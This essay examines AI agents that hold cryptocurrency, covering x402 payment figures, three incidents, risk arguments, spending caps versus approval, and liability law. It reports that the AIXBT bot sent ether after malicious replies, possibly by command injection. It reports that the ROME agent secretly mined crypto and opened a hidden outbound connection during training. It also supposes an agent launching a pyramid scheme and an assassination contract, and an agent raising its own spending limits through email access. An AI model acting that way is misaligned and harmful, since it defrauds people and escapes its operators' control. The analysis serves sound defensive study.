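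Counts of downloads and dependent projects, the usual measures of a software package's use, don't show how many agents hold money. An automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a project can list AgentKit as a dependency but run only on the test network. Blockchain records don't show the number either, because a transfer looks the same whichever toolkit created it.

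Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the trading firm Keyrock, states that Coinbase has deployed "tens of thousands of agents". That figure covers Coinbase's agents in general, so AgentKit could account for most of them or very few.

### What the x402 figures count

Payments through x402 are easier to count. 채's September 2026 article gives 176 million agent payments worth $73 million, or about 41 cents each. The figures come from Keyrock's May 2026 report, which was also Fortune's source for the $73 million. ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026, so the total was already four months old when the September article appeared.

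Keyrock produced the report with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all have products for agent payments. Most payments were below the 41-cent average. Harvey puts the median between one and ten cents, and 76% of payments were below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card transaction.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, about a fifth of Keyrock's dollar total for nearly the same period. Visa's figures exclude payments that Visa and the data company Artemis identified as tests or as wash activity, in which someone pays themselves to inflate the figures. Visa sells card payments, so it has an interest in a low total, while Keyrock's partners have an interest in a high one.

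A developer can inflate the number of x402 payments at almost no cost by sending the same cent back and forth indefinitely, because a company called a facilitator submits the payments to the blockchain and pays the gas. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 for about $356,000 in gas, which the facilitators would pay.

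To find artificial traffic, Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their money and whether it returned to the same source. They couldn't rely on speed or regularity, because a real agent also pays quickly and at regular intervals. They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. These payments made up 54% of the $44.1 million total.

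Another 63.8% of payments were between wallets in a linked group. Some of these may be legitimate, for instance if a platform funds its customers' agents from one account, but they aren't evidence that anyone outside the group bought anything. The remaining 15% may have gone to independent sellers. Payments that could not be proven artificial totaled at most $20.3 million, and only $187,861 could be shown to have reached a service that the researchers could name from Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers.

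The catalogue itself was mostly duplicates. Its 25,163 offers on Base led to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Speculation also inflated the numbers. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* attributes much of the early surge to PING, a memecoin that people obtained by making small x402 payments. Some analysts attribute about half of all x402 transactions to it. These payments had a buyer and a seller, but they were more like the trades of the agent-token boom than like an agent's payment for a server.

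Even a genuine purchase may not involve an agent, because any simple script can pay through x402. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to separate agents' payments from scripts' for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. He started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million in total, made on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Keyrock counted more money over a shorter period, so the two must have included different transfers. Hodge then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money, $25.6 million, remained.

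Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The higher figure includes any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The lower figure includes only those who also kept this up for months and either appeared in a public registry of agents or bought from more than one seller. Both figures would exclude an agent that buys the same one-cent forecast every hour, so the true share could be higher.

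In late July 2026 Armstrong predicted that agents would eventually make more transactions than all humans combined. Hodge estimated that the agents he could identify on x402 were spending about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

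## Who answers when an agent controls money

A single agent can lose far more at once than all the agents Hodge identified spend in a month. One well-known incident was a theft and another was a mistaken gift. In a third incident, an agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have run on AgentKit.

### Three incidents

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, sent about 55 ETH to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that developers built the bot on Virtuals Protocol, and that its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. Yet the bot sent the money after two "malicious replies". *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025)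 attributes the loss to command injection, which The Block had raised only as a possibility.

The two explanations are compatible if the intruder used the dashboard to feed the replies to the bot. In that case, the operator's access control failed first, and the model then followed instructions from a source that looked authorised. The wallet also had no cap that would have stopped the transfer, and it held real ether, although the maintainer described it as a "simulation wallet" for model portfolios.

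The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. These steps protect what is left, but they don't bring back the ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. AIXBT's token was down more than 21% that day, so the breach probably cost its holders money as well.

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens without being attacked. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the agent on 20 February 2026 using the OpenClaw framework. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he gave it $50,000 in SOL to turn into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply.

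On 22 February an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent had been answering such requests with a sarcastic post and a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, but this time it sent all 52 million of its tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash traces the mistake to a crash. The name of a tool call had exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the old session would no longer load and Pash had to start a new one. The agent learned from its old conversations that it gave tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterward, and assumed that it had just bought the whole balance.

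The memory system failed, and then the model failed to detect that $300 could not have bought 5% of the supply. A limit on transfer size could have caught both errors. Pash had put little emphasis on guardrails, advising developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do.

Published figures for the loss differ widely. According to MetaTrader's *Solana Beggar Scores $442K From AI Agent Error*, the transaction the agent posted showed $441,788. Pash rounds this up to $450,000, while ForkLog put it at about $250,000. Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to tip $100 in SOL and that the mistake raised SOL's price by 32%. Pash's account contradicts the first claim, and the price rise was presumably in LOBSTAR, because SOL's market is far too big for one gift to move it by a third.

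All these figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that the recipient couldn't get. He sold everything within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received around $40,000. The agent's wallet earned a fee on every LOBSTAR trade, and publicity about the mistake set off a rush of trading. By the end of the weekend the wallet held more than $300,000, so other people trading the memecoin had in effect paid for the error.

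An Alibaba-affiliated team was training an agent called ROME, which had no instructions involving cryptocurrency. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, and the traffic always coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code.

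The agent had diverted graphics processors from its own training to mining, or doing computations that earn new coins on a blockchain. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require them.

The team's account gives no date, coin or amount. The mining used computing time that nobody can recover. The researchers responded by tightening restrictions and adding training examples of safe behaviour. When the story became news in March 2026, Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), made it sound like an escape. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* follows the paper more closely by describing the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. It is unclear how mining could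 have earned the agent any reward.

Both the model's training and the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model, failed here. A spending limit would not have helped, because mining brings money in.

### Why crypto might make agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels treat these incidents as early evidence that giving agents crypto creates new kinds of harm, ones that would not arise if the agents used ordinary money. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains:

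- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government stands between payer and recipient, so nobody can halt a payment or freeze an account.
- **Immutability:** nobody can reverse a payment that the network has accepted or, in most cases, delete a smart contract.
- **Pseudonymity:** the ledger shows addresses and not names.
- **Trustless transactions:** a smart contract pays out automatically when someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

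They derive three routes to harm from these properties. They use "autonomy" to mean that sovereignty and immutability make an agent's harmful actions hard to stop or undo. "Anonymity" means that it is hard to trace those actions to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was involved. "Automaticity" means that an agent could easily recruit helpers, who don't need to trust it or even know that it is a program, because the contract guarantees their pay.

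The paper illustrates all three with a pyramid scheme. Someone gives an agent a wallet and tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that pays early investors with later investors' money. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may go on attracting victims after the operator switches off the agent. Investigators may not be able to link the contract to the agent, which could meanwhile launch others. In the most extreme version, the agent bets some of the proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a reward for killing them.

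Agents already have most of what they need for the early steps. AgentKit's actions included issuing tokens and advertising them on X, and the instruction to the agent resembles the one Pash gave Lobstar Wilde. The last step is much more speculative. The agent would have to find a willing killer, and the contract would need a reliable way to establish what had happened, since a smart contract cannot observe the world by itself.

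Marino and Juels acknowledge several counterarguments. Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them, so a scheme that collected USDC would be less sovereign than one that collected ether. Exchanges that follow identification rules can give investigators the name of a customer who converts crypto into ordinary money. Anyone can read the ledger, and analysts sometimes work out who is behind an address. Immutability also has exceptions, because some contracts include a way to change them and Ethereum's community once reversed the effects of a theft.

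They answer that these controls can be evaded. Criminals still launder money through stablecoins despite the freezing powers, some exchanges barely check identities, and people who can spend stablecoins directly may not need an exchange. This is convincing for determined human criminals, but it is less clear that an agent could evade the controls as well, particularly one whose wallet belongs to a company like Coinbase. If Coinbase's enclave holds the key, Coinbase can refuse to sign transactions, although it could not take down a contract that the agent had already published.

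Another objection is that agents would only be committing existing blockchain crimes. People have run pyramid schemes on smart contracts for years, and Marino and Juels cite a New Zealand court's conviction of a promoter over one worth $1.7 million. They respond that agents can operate at a larger scale, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as acquiring money. This supports a narrower claim than "categorically new". The crimes are familiar, but an agent may commit one without any person having chosen to, unlike in the New Zealand case.

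The three incidents support only part of the argument. Irreversibility hurt AIXBT and prevented Pash from canceling the gift. But in every case the operators knew which agent was responsible and could switch it off. Nobody has shown that any of the agents hid behind a pseudonym or recruited anyone to do harm.

### Automation or autonomy

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Juels co-wrote and co-edited the survey, so this partly refines his own position.

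The survey separates two meanings of "autonomy". An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if people cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a person approving each step, which is a form of automation that ordinary financial systems can also offer. It provides neither kind of autonomy, because it does not make the model more intelligent, and whoever runs the model's servers can still turn them off.

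According to the survey, blockchains have the added benefit of processing an agent's payment like anyone else's and making it hard for others to block. Marino and Juels call this property sovereignty. Both fraudsters and developers whose agents buy weather forecasts will value it.

The survey's argument works for the agents described so far, which all ran on somebody's machines, but it would fail for an agent that no single operator could switch off. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain project Oasis that lets developers run agents on a decentralised network of protected hardware. The survey also lists unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts among the dangers that researchers should study.

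Even for an ordinary agent, being able to turn off the server gives the operator less control than it seems to. Pash could have shut down Lobstar Wilde a second after the transfer and the tokens would still have been gone. An operator needs some way to stop a bad payment before the network accepts it, either by capping what the agent can spend or by requiring it to get approval.

### Coinbase's changing answer

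On 11 February 2026, Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, which PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes as building on AgentKit. Coinbase complained in its announcement that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". In a post on X, which ForkLog reproduced, it promised that agents could transact "without human intervention".

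Coinbase offered spending limits instead of approval. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, the owner can cap the size of each transaction and the total an agent spends in a session. Coinbase keeps the private key, as it does with AgentKit's server wallets, and screens transactions for links to crime. AgentKit left developers to add limits themselves, so building them into the product was an improvement.

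The login is a weaker point. The wallet's user signs in with a six-digit code that Coinbase emails them. Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, tells an agent with access to email that it can complete this step itself. But Circle, which issues USDC and has a similar wallet, warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the code can log in and change the spending limits.

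In the version that connects to chat assistants through the Model Context Protocol, Coinbase directs users to a wallet screen to check their limits. If an agent that can read the owner's email can also reach that screen and change the settings, it can raise its own limits, and so can an attacker who takes over the agent.

Base MCP, which Coinbase released in May 2026, returns control to the user by requiring their approval for each transfer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, calls systems that need approval for each transaction "co-pilot systems" and reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for those that don't.

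Coinbase for Agents, which followed in June, falls between the two. The owner can limit the possible loss by putting little money in its separate portfolio, and a user who asks for a repeated strategy seems to authorise the plan rather than each trade. Coinbase therefore offers agents different amounts of freedom for different uses, rather than simply giving them less over time.

### What approval costs and what caps miss

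Having a person approve every payment is slow. If each check takes five seconds, approving a thousand one-cent purchases takes 83 minutes, for a total of $10. Few people would use an agent that way, and the small payments for which Coinbase designed x402 would be impractical. An agent that trades overnight also can't wait for its owner to wake up and approve each trade.

People also stop reading the requests they approve. Marino and Juels suggest requiring human approval only for unusual transactions, and they want researchers to study how an agent might trick people into approving them. A person who sees one request a week will probably read it more carefully than someone who sees fifty a day. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have been easy to catch, since it was more than a thousand times the size of the intended gift.

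Caps are fast, but they limit only the amount an agent spends. An agent with a $100 session cap can spend all $100 on worthless data or send it to a thief, and if it can start a new session, it may be able to do it again. A cap in dollars also requires a price for whatever the agent sends. That is easy for USDC but much harder for a two-day-old memecoin whose market price was about eleven times what the recipient could get for it.

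Spending caps also do little when the harm doesn't come from spending. Publishing a fraudulent smart contract costs very little on a network with low fees, so the agent in Marino and Juels's example could stay under almost any limit while its victims lost large sums. A developer can prevent this only by not letting the agent publish contracts, or by having someone review them first. For an ordinary shopping agent, a sensible arrangement is a low cap for routine purchases, required approval for anything above it, and a list of permitted recipients. The agent should not be able to change any of these.

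### Who bears the loss

An agent cannot compensate anyone for its mistakes because it legally owns nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents have no legal status, and that an agent acting through a company still depends on that company's human directors or beneficiaries. Responsibility therefore has to fall on someone else, usually the person who deployed the agent or the person who lost the money.

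Coinbase has largely avoided liability for AgentKit's code by publishing it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence provides software without a warranty and excludes contributors' liability for damages unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. If a bug makes an agent send 50 USDC instead of 5, the developer will probably have to cover the difference. The hosted wallets have separate terms of service.

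American law dealt with software agents long before language models. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to make a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. An owner therefore can't escape a purchase just because the agent chose it.

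These laws leave open the harder question of when an agent's payment counts as its owner's act. If an attacker takes over the agent, the owner can argue that the payment wasn't their act. That argument is weaker if the agent misunderstands its instructions, because the owner chose to let the agent act. A court may order someone to return money received by mistake, but the owner first has to find the recipient. A lawsuit over a $300 payment would also cost more than it recovered.

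US rules give consumers with bank accounts more protection by limiting what they can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, although the rules generally don't cover transfers by someone the consumer has willingly given access. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying these rules to some digital-currency accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Even under the proposal, an owner who had deliberately given an agent access might not have been protected.

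The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation makes a company that holds crypto for clients liable if it loses their assets or keys through an incident attributable to it. This would help a client if the company's security failed, but much less if the company correctly signed a foolish payment that the agent had requested.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They compensate for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), the identity, permission and accountability frameworks that agents would need are still being built.

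The pyramid scheme is the hardest case for existing law. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and an operator who only asked the agent for more crypto may not have had it. The victims could still sue the operator for negligence if they could identify them.
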